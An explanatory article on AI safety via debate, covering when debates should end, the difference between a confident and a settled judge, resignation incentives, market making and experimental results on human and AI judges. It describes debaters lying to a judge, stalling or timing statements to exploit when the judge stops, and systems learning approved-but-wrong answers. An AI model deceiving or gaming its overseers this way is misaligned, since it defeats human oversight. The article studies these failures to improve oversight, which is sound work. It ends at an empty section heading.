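# When a debate between AI systems is finished, and what happens when the human judge cannot decide

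## What is a debate between AI systems, and when is it supposed to end?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions well when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer in front of a judge, usually a person, whose verdict is used as the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their proposal included a rule for ending a debate and another for narrowing disputes too large to put before the judge.

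### Why people may be unable to check the answer

Much of the training behind today's chatbots relies on human approval. People compare outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For a third kind, a person cannot tell whether the result is right, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle. One remedy that Irving and colleagues consider is a second system that points out flaws. But its criticism may itself be mistaken, so something then has to point out the flaws in the criticism. Repeating this step produces a debate.

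*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. Such an agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, then pick the most surprising one and write the paper around it. The paper might look fine, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to assess. Software and formal mathematics are easier to assess, since test cases or a proof checker can often supply the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts these fields with "fuzzier" domains like creative writing and experimental design, where training still relies on human experts or on ratings by other models.

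People also have limits, including the bias, lack of time to think and missing expertise described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law. A system that learns from human approval may come to give answers that sound right but are wrong. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since it might have no notion of truth apart from what people approve.

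The volume of AI output is also a problem for human reviewers. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say volume may overwhelm reviewers long before the output gets too hard for experts. Debate mostly helps with difficulty rather than volume, since someone still has to judge each debate, although Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it handle most of them. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar method in production.

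### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question, such as whether to interview a job applicant, along with any background material, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The instruction to the judge can be as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a closely related scheme at Google DeepMind, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They polled the judge eight times on each debate; if six votes went to the first debater, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues point out that rewarding both debaters when both are honest would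 require a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and that two debaters with a shared reward could settle on a consistent pair of lies.

Neither debater has to lie, because both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer, though, to see whether the debater with the right answer wins. After training, the system just states its answer, so the user doesn't need to watch a debate.

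All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies should expect to lose to an equally able opponent, and training that rewards winning should favour honesty. They hope that both debaters try to tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. In the original proposal, the judge also had to vote against any debater caught lying. The experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed this rule.

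Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as something to test in each setting. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that the most convincing answer is also the most accurate in a debate over the solution to a system of equations, but a compelling lie might win a debate over immigration policy. Recent results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, the critic, whose job was to attack the other debater's solution, won almost every time by writing at length. Once they capped the critic's word count, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without an opponent.

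### Alaska, Bali and the stopping rule

Irving and colleagues use a small example to explain how a debate should end. The question is where to go on vacation, and the debaters are Alice and Bob.

Alice first suggests Alaska. The judge has nothing against Alaska but cannot know whether somewhere better exists. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge now prefers Bali and may even think the choice is obvious. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport, so Bali now looks impossible and the judge prefers Alaska again. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which the judge had not known, and the judge goes back to preferring Bali.

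The judge could honestly have given a verdict at several points before the end. A verdict after the third statement would have rewarded Alice for an objection that Bob could answer. In training, the harm would last, because the system would learn that such objections win debates.

Under the 2018 stopping rule, a debate ends when the debater who is behind no longer believes that one more statement could win the judge over, and resigns. For an AI debater, believing this need only mean assigning a low probability to winning by continuing. The judge's own certainty does not end the debate. "We do not stop when the human thinks they can correctly judge," Irving and colleagues write. In the example, Alice moves next. If she can answer the point about the expedited service, she does, and the judge may swing back to Alaska. If she can't, she resigns and Bob wins. The version in *AI Safety Needs Social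 Scientists* ends this way, when the Alaska side has no more points to make.

The rule distinguishes between being confident and being settled, which may feel the same to the judge. A judge is confident when they assign a high probability to one answer, and settled when no further statement, once answered, would change their verdict. After the second statement, the judge was confident but far from settled, and could not have noticed this because nobody had yet mentioned the passport. Alice had the passport objection ready, which is why the rule leaves the decision to stop to her.

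*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example of a debater resigning. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. One says the animal in it is a dog, and the other says it is a cat whose ear is sticking out from behind some bricks. The first debater replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the head, and marks the spot. The spot is all one colour, and the second debater answers, "I resign."

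The 2018 proposal is not quite consistent about how a debate ends. Its formal rules have the debaters speak up to a fixed limit and do not mention resigning. Recent experiments also use fixed limits. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns, and Kenton and colleagues allowed one critique and at most one rebuttal. Researchers probably choose fixed limits partly for convenience. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debate can stop automatically after a set number of rounds, but a judge has to notice when the debaters have nothing relevant left to say.

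### One path through the tree

The vacation debate left out nearly everything one might say about the two places, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, or that Alaska is cold on average but pleasant in summer. The possible arguments and replies form a tree that branches at every turn. If a debater had five sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 5⁶, or 15,625, possible six-turn debates, and the judge would read only one of them.

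The one path that the debaters take can be evidence about the others because they chose it. Alice wants to win, so she raises the objection to Bali that she expects to do best. If it fails, her weaker objections would presumably have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes one of the paths not taken. The Alaska side says that Bali is far too hot, and the Bali side replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska side then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, but the Bali side points out that it is January, so Alaska loses again, arguably by more.

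Irving and colleagues put a two-statement debate into symbols. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice has a winning statement exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some x that the judge accepts whatever y Bob chooses. To check this directly, the judge would have to go through every possible x and every reply to it. But if Alice plays her best x and Bob his best y, the verdict on that single exchange comes out the same as the whole search would. Longer debates add further alternations of the same kind. The board game Go works similarly. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of continuations, yet a novice can watch two strong players finish one game, count the score and learn something about that move.

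The quality of the evidence depends on how well the debaters argue. If Alice overlooks a decisive objection, or misjudges which of her objections is strongest, the better answer can lose. The two debaters should also be about equally skilled, which is easy to arrange when one model plays both sides. The judge also has to accept the unfamiliar convention that a flaw in one argument is enough to lose, even if the debater offered several others. Competitive debaters are used to something closer to the opposite, since they lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered.

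Because a debate follows a single path, a debater can't switch to a better answer partway through, which may seem unfair. If Alice had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" instead of bringing up the passport, she might well have named the best of the three destinations, since Hawaii is warm and in the United States. According to Irving and colleagues, Bob should still win, because Alice chose to defend Alaska and Bali was a sufficient reply to it. This debate may end with the wrong destination, but in training, losing teaches the system to open with Hawaii next time. If the judge accepted the switch, they would have to hear a new debate about Hawaii, and Alice could then switch again. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. They are interested in the end point of training, where they assume that both debaters already use the best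 arguments available.

One of their experiments suggests how much it helps to hold a debater to its answer. The debaters were search programs that saw an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge. When the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, it could change its false answer during the game, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%. Revealing pixels is very different from arguing in words, so these figures are weak evidence about verbal debates. The mechanism plausibly carries over, though, because a debater committed to one false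 answer has fewer ways to evade refutation. Elasky and colleagues likewise forbid their language-model debaters to switch positions partway through.

### When the dispute is too large to show

The full reasoning will often be too long or too technical for the judge to follow, and the second of the 2018 rules is for such cases. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says the debate can then turn to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until it reaches a claim "simple enough for direct judging". In this process of narrowing, one debater picks out the part of the opponent's case it considers wrong, the opponent defends that part in more detail, and they repeat this until a single small claim remains, which the judge checks directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure as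 debating a single "branch", with the human judge ruling only on the sub-problem at the end of it.

The stopping rule relies on a debater admitting that it has nothing more to offer. Under a zero-sum reward, a losing debater has little to gain by admitting this, so it is unclear how anyone would know that the judge has settled. Narrowing requires the debate to reach a small claim that a person can check, and it is not obvious what should happen if it never does.

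## What does it mean for a judge to be settled, and who should end the debate?

A judge can be confident without being settled, as in the vacation debate. An experimenter can measure confidence by asking the judge, but whether the judge is settled depends on statements that nobody has made yet.

### A working definition

The following working definition was made up for this discussion. A transcript is settled to horizon k if the debater who is behind cannot change the verdict within k more statements when the other debater replies as well as it can. The debater who is behind speaks first and the other always gets to reply, so k is even.

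For k = 2, let V(t) be the verdict that the judge would give after reading transcript t. The transcript is settled when

∀x ∃y V(t, x, y) = V(t),

that is, when for every statement x that the losing debater could add, the leading debater has some reply y that leaves the verdict where it was. A longer horizon adds further pairs of statement and reply, and the verdict has to hold after each reply.

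Suppose a judge must decide whether a painting dates from the seventeenth century. Alice argues that it does, Bob argues that it is a forgery, and the judge puts the probability that it is genuine at 0.70. Bob points out that the white paint contains titanium, and that painters could not buy titanium white until about 1920. The probability falls to 0.35. Alice then produces a restorer's 1955 invoice for work on the same patch of paint, and the probability rises to 0.75. Bob's statement reversed the verdict, but only until Alice answered it. If none of his other objections would have done better, the judge was already settled to horizon 2 at 0.70.

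Now suppose there is no invoice, and the judge starts at 0.95 because the painting looks right and nobody has mentioned the paint. Bob brings up the titanium, and the probability drops to 0.20. Alice's best reply is that someone may have contaminated the sample, which only raises the probability to 0.40. At 0.95, this judge was much more confident than the first one but was not settled.

Whether a judge is settled also depends on the horizon. Bob may know that the restorer's studio closed in 1948, but he can only use this objection once Alice has relied on the invoice. If she has no other answer, the first judge was settled to horizon 2 but not to horizon 4.

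Nobody could apply this definition directly in a real debate, because the judge would have to read every branch of the argument tree to the chosen depth, and reading some branches would change what the judge thinks of the others. Every practical stopping rule therefore relies on an indirect sign that the judge has settled.

### Asking the judge along the way

The judge's changes of opinion are one such sign. Irving and colleagues argue that by the final statement, further argument should no longer convince the judge. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, debate is not working. They point out that experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements.

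The readings to compare are those taken after replies. In the first version of the painting debate, the readings are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.75, but the 0.35 was taken while Bob's objection stood unanswered. The other two differ by only 0.05, so the judge has hardly moved. Persistent swings from one reply to the next are good evidence that the judge has not settled. A steady opinion is much weaker evidence that the judge has settled, since it may only mean that neither debater has yet raised the point that matters.

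Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model in which both patterns appear. In their general version, the debaters take turns until their exchange belongs to a set of "terminated dialogues", which the designer of the debate chooses along with the other rules. The judge then runs a single check on the world and assigns the rewards.

Most of their results concern a simpler game, the feature debate. The world is a long list of numbers, called features, and each statement truthfully reveals one of them. Each debater answers a question about some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. The judge has patience for N statements from each debater, then makes a best estimate from the revealed features. A debater scores well if its answer is closer to this estimate than its opponent's.

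How long the debate needs to be depends on how many features matter. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. If it depends on N + 1, the debate is one statement too short and may be of little use, because the error averages 1/2 for some questions and, in the worst case, reaches the maximum of 1 for others.

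The question behind the average figure is whether an odd number of the N + 1 features equal 1. If the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at exactly 1/2 until the last feature is revealed, then jumps to the right answer. An experimenter polling this judge would see no change before that point. Now suppose the judge believes that 1s are rare, but every feature is a 1. After each statement the judge is confident that no more 1s are coming, but the next statement reveals another, so the judge's opinion flips every time. The 2018 test would detect that the second judge is unsettled but miss that the first is too, although a judge who stays at 1/2 at least doesn't mistake that estimate for a verdict.

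Debaters can also increase the number of statements a debate needs. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Before anyone mentions either, they cancel out and the judge's estimate is right. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops sharply, and the honest debater has to use a statement to explain the fix. With enough such pairs, or with problems that take several statements to resolve, a dishonest debater can stall until the judge's patience runs out. Adding rounds doesn't obviously help if the dishonest debater can use them to keep stalling.

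They do identify one kind of debate in which an outsider can prove that it is safe to stop. The arguments must be independent pieces of evidence, and each debater must present its evidence from strongest to weakest. The strengths of the arguments then add up, if one measures the judge's belief in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it), and no argument a debater has left can be stronger than its latest one. Suppose the log-odds stand at 3 in Alice's favour, Bob needs to bring them below 0, and his last argument was worth 0.4. With five statements left he can gain at most 2, so the judge can stop without affecting the outcome. This judge is settled in a stronger sense than the working definition requires, since Bob would fail even if Alice said nothing more. Choosing between two cars on their pros and cons might come close to these conditions.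 A debate like the one about the painting does not, because there the force of one statement depends entirely on another.

### Five ways to end a debate

The table compares five stopping rules. A debater that controls or can predict when the debate ends may be able to speak last or stall until time runs out.

| Stopping rule | Who controls the end | Who gains from prolonging the debate | Who has the last word |
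|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of statements | The designer, in advance | Nobody can prolong it, but a debater may gain by stalling until the limit | Whoever the schedule puts last, unless both speak at once |
| Judge's choice | The judge | The debater who is behind | Whoever spoke just before the judge stopped |
| Resignation | The debater who is behind | The same debater, if speaking is cheap | The debater who is ahead |
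| Measured stability | A program that tracks opinions | The debater who is behind | Depends on when the program takes its readings |
| Passed checks | A threshold that the designer sets in advance | The AI system defending the claim, until it reaches the threshold | The person, who carries out the final check |

The simplest rule is to end the debate after **a fixed number of statements**. Its most obvious weakness is that one debater gets the last word. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the second debater always revealed the last pixel. With four pixels and a dishonest debater free to change its answer, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. When the dishonest debater had to commit to its answer in advance, the honest debater won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time, respectively. So precommitment removed most of the advantage of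 speaking last, at least in this very simple game.

Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies, including having both debaters speak at the same time, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap like the extra points the second player gets in Go. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous statements because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. Kovařík and Carey suggest using the advantage from speaking order as a warning sign. If reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

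A fixed quota can also hide how much each side has left to say. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each, to learn whether raising the minimum wage tends to help productivity. If one economist has 32 examples and the other has 8, both can supply four, and the politician learns nothing. Their solution is to make the request arbitrarily harder, for instance by preferring examples from countries with seven-letter names, since the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify. In one version, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random and sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the economist with only 8 would win about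 0.2% of the time. This works only if the politician can verify each example and the number of examples is what matters.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the human judges decided when to end the debate. This rule saves the judge's time, but it lets a debate end because the judge feels confident. Debaters can also exploit it. A debater that can tell when the judge is about to stop has an incentive to save its most striking statement for that moment, even if the statement would not survive a reply.

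A third party could decide instead. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) tests a separate model trained both to stop a discussion and to pick the final answer. In these discussions, copies of a small language model compared answers, with no reward for beating each other. On one set of reasoning questions, the moderator reached 72.0% accuracy when it did both jobs. Accuracy was 62.0% when it only picked the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 66.2% when it only chose when to stop and a majority vote settled the answer. Knowing when to stop and knowing who is right may therefore be closely related skills, which is a reason to doubt that a weak judge could know when to stop without knowing who is right.

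Under **measured stability**, a statistic determines when the debate ends, rather than anyone's decision. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* describes a panel of language-model judges that debate until their opinions are stable according to a statistical test. Morandi (2026) details a rule of this kind in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. After each round, a model scores how far the debating models agree, from 0 to 1. The program divides the likelihood of that score if the models had usefully converged by its likelihood if they had not, and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. The debate stops when the total rises above about 2.94 or falls below about −2.94, thresholds that correspond to a 5% error rate under the test's assumptions. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which ends the debate after one round.

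On school-level mathematics problems, this rule stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and gave 97.0% accuracy, against 99.0% for a fixed five rounds, which used nearly four times as many model calls. On multiple-choice exam questions, it failed to stop the debate before the eight-round limit in 99.5% of cases. The agreement score there was about the same whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so the running total rarely moved far enough to end the debate. Morandi rightly treats this failure to stop as a useful warning, but it also means that the rule needs test questions with known answers before anyone can rely on it.

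Simpler rules give no such warning. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that when discussions stopped as soon as all the models agreed, they lasted fewer than two rounds on average, and the models sometimes talked each other into a unanimous wrong answer. Debaters with opposed rewards have less reason to drift into agreement, but they have more reason to manipulate the statistic. A debater who is ahead could keep repeating safe points so that the judge's opinion looks stable before the opponent has made its main point. A program should at least wait until the losing debater has had several turns.

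**A count of passed checks** comes from a setting with only one AI system. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a language model defends a fixed claim and a person questions it. In the main example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The person picks one requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions must not overlap, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records.

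Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes the check as a fallible person performs it:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. They reject it as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

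The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check misses the conflict 99% of the time. If the person checks correctly 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk down to 5%. Stronger checks make reviews much shorter. In another example, where q is 0.20 and c starts at 0.985 and falls slightly each round, two checks are enough for a 10% risk. But each further check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake, so if the person also wants to accept true claims at least 80% of the time, the review should run for no more than eleven checks.

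This is the only rule in the table with a guarantee of this kind, but it depends on knowing q and c. We can get q from the structure of the task, as we do for the schedule. An average success rate is not enough for c, because the limit has to hold even when the model presents its answers in a way that makes checking harder. The protocol also does not cover contested judgments or claims with no clear truth value, which are a large part of what debate is for.

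Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations without the prescribed checks, in which one model questioned another and accepted the answer once it was satisfied. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on difficult science questions, the answers it accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On a harder exam, it accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25.0% of the right ones. A questioner's acceptance is therefore evidence that an answer is right only if the questioner can tell good replies from bad ones.

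### When should a losing debater resign?

Resignation leaves the decision to the debater best placed to know whether anything remains to be said, but gives it little reason to be honest about it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a debater that resigns gets 0. One that speaks again has some chance p that the verdict is reversed after the opponent's reply, so its expected score is p, which is never less than 0. Unless speaking carries a penalty, resigning therefore never scores better than speaking, and a debater trained only to win should talk for as long as the rules allow.

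A small charge for speaking changes this. If each statement costs c, one more statement is worth p − c, so the debater should resign once its estimate of p falls below c. With a charge of 0.05, a debater with an 8% chance of reversing the verdict speaks and expects to gain 0.03. With a 3% chance, it resigns. An objection that takes three statements to develop needs a chance of more than about 15% to be worth starting. The designer can keep the game zero-sum by paying the charge to the opponent. (This calculation is only an illustration. The 2018 proposal does not explain why a losing debater would resign.)

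When a debater resigns, the judge can conclude that it thought its chances were below the charge, c. If the charge is tiny, resignation is strong evidence that the debater saw little chance of success, but debates are long and full of hopeless objections. A large charge shortens debates, but some sound objections never come up. For example, with a charge of 0.3, a debater with a one-in-four chance of exposing a serious error would keep quiet.

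Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem with all-or-nothing verdicts. A Go player who is behind often starts a reckless fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning, and only winning counts. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle argument that could be decisive, which would be useful, or try a bold lie. They suggest letting the judge give one debater a graded score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score.

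Graded scores would also make some debaters stop voluntarily. For example, a debater with a score of −0.2 might have a lie that has a 10% chance of raising its score to 0.5 and a 90% chance of lowering it to −0.6. Under an all-or-nothing verdict, it should try the lie because it is otherwise losing. Under graded scoring, the lie has an expected score of −0.49, so the debater does better to stop at −0.2. The difficulty is that the judge has to give meaningful scores, not just pick a winner.

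Even with the right charge, resignation is only as informative as the debater's estimate of p. A debater may not find the objection that would have reversed the verdict. Irving and colleagues also warn that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute. The weaker debater would then resign against a false answer. Having one model play both sides evens out their strength but probably also gives them the same blind spots, so both copies are likely to miss the same objections.

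The debater may also misjudge the judge. It could have the decisive objection but resign because it wrongly expects the judge not to follow the argument. It could also keep talking because it overestimates how easily the judge can be swayed. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from one group of judges may predict that group well but a new judge badly. Developers could test for this by occasionally making a debater continue after it tries to resign. If the charge is 0.05 and the verdict then changes much more than 5% of the time, the debaters are giving up too early.

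Some experiments don't allow debaters to resign. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently for its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards saying the same thing. This is reasonable for studying judges, but experiments with this rule can't show whether a debater's decision to give up is a good signal.

On balance, the debater who is behind seems the best choice to end the debate, provided that there is a penalty for continuing and a fixed limit on the debate's length. Nobody else looks as hard for a reason to continue. The judge's opinions after each reply would then serve as a check on the debaters, and occasionally refusing a resignation would test the stopping rule.

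### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) instead proposes training one model, the forecaster, to predict what the judge will believe at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever argument will move the judge furthest from that prediction. The forecaster sees the argument and predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing. After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the adversary.

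In the painting example without the invoice, a forecaster that predicted 0.95 would do badly, because the adversary would bring up the titanium. With practice it should learn to predict something nearer 0.40 before anyone has mentioned the paint. Hubinger compares the prediction to a price on a betting market where a trader can influence the event people are betting on. If the price is stable despite that influence, it must already reflect anything the trader could do. Similarly, a stable prediction should match what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could move them. This is close to a transcript that is settled to a very long horizon, except that the judge need not have read the transcript.

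Here the adversary may gain from prolonging the process. It earns a reward each time it moves the judge away from the prediction, so an adversary that plans ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger notes that Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar for information that changes one's mind, and that Paul Christiano had rejected her scheme because of this problem. Hubinger proposes training the adversary to maximize only its next reward, so that it gives all its useful information at once. He thinks this might even be an advantage, since it may be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) extends market making to groups of language models and likewise allows for agents without access to past information.

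A reader's comment on the post raises a serious objection. The judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves, with no particular reason to trust whoever supplied them, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of a million numbers and the judge can only add two at a time. Debaters who disagree about the total can narrow the dispute to one half of the list, then to half of that half, and reach a single number in about twenty steps. In market making, according to the comment, the judge would need roughly a million steps.

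## Do judges stop at the right time, and do longer debates help?

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University let human judges decide when each debate was over. The experiment is early and its AI debaters were weak. But most later experiments have fixed the number of rounds in advance, so it is probably still the best evidence on what people do when they are free to stop.

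### A story the judge could not read

Each judge answered a difficult reading-comprehension question about a science fiction story without seeing the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best decoy. Two debaters who had read the story defended one answer each. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine.

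The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns with the judge. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge then either ended the debate or asked for another round. Outside knowledge was almost useless because the stories were fictional. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

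Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. They completed 413 sessions. In 154 sessions both debaters were people, and in 87 GPT-4 played both debaters. The other 172 were consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single adviser who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The adviser was a person in 96 consultancies and GPT-4 in 76.

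Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancies with a human adviser. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a mistake in the answer key. Debate had no accuracy advantage with GPT-4, where judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. This was partly because GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. When defending the wrong answer, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

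Debate has also beaten consultancy in later studies with better AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and models tuned to be persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

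### What another round is worth

The New York judges tried to maximise a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard.

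Because the score is logarithmic, judges expect to score highest by reporting what they really believe. A judge who believes one answer is right with probability p, and says so, expects to score p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) before any deduction for rounds. This is the negative of the judge's remaining uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right, should therefore ask for another round only if they expect it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

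| Judge's confidence | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Share of it that one round must remove to be worth the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 62% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | More than all of it |

Suppose a judge is at 80% and thinks the next round has a two-thirds chance of moving them to 95% and a one-third chance of moving them to 50%. Their expected uncertainty after the round is 0.52 bits, so the round should remove about 0.20 bits, four times the penalty for another round. A judge at 99.5% should stop, because even a round certain to reveal the answer would remove less uncertainty than the penalty.

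Judges should also look more than one round ahead. An objection that takes three rounds to develop carries a penalty of 0.15, but it may be well worth hearing even if the first of those rounds removes almost no uncertainty.

Michael and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.05 per round after pilot experiments. A judge who is 90% confident needs to gain only two percentage points of confidence from another round to offset it, and the researchers expected this to be enough incentive to continue. Their judges still often stopped too early. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of judging another round, which the score didn't include, also discouraged judges from continuing.

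Overconfidence is a more basic problem with the rule. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Suppose a judge reports 99.5% confidence but belongs to a group that is right 88% of the time. By the judge's own estimate, only 0.045 bits of uncertainty remain, so there is no point in continuing. The true figure is 0.53 bits, more than ten times the penalty for a round. The judge's expected score is about −0.92, compared with −0.53 for someone who reported 88%. That difference is equal to the penalty for nearly eight more rounds.

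A larger reward for accuracy would not necessarily help an overconfident judge, who expects to gain almost nothing by continuing. Below 90% confidence, though, the judges of human debates were right more often than they expected. So the miscalibration was worst near the top of the scale, where judges are supposed to stop under the rule.

In the consultancies with human advisers, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have got by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. The charges for extra rounds came to about 0.2 on average, so the score would have been slightly below −1 even without them. Under a logarithmic score, a few very confident mistakes can cancel out many correct verdicts. Human debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than reporting 50%.

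### Verdicts that came too soon

The judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of the 154 human debates. Michael and colleagues read these debates and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes giving one debate several labels. In 25% of them (about six), the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8% (about two), the judge had changed their mind and stopped straight away.

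A judge who stops right after changing their mind makes the same mistake as one who decides when Alice brings up the passport, before Bob has replied.

The researchers propose requiring at least one extra round after the first round and after any change of mind. If the extra round had corrected all eight of these verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, since some of the judges would have stuck with the wrong answer, and extra rounds might have led others to abandon the right one. The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so we don't know how many right verdicts came after one round and can't tell how much riskier it was to stop there.

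None of the later experiments described below tested the compulsory extra round, because they fixed the number of rounds or left the decision to an AI system. An experimenter could easily test it by recording the judge's verdict when the judge wants to stop, requiring one more round, and measuring how often the verdict changes and in which direction.

Two other errors were more common than stopping too early. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. An extra round gives the debater another chance to find the evidence, but it is less clear that it would help an inattentive judge.

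### Why the debaters paid nothing for extra rounds

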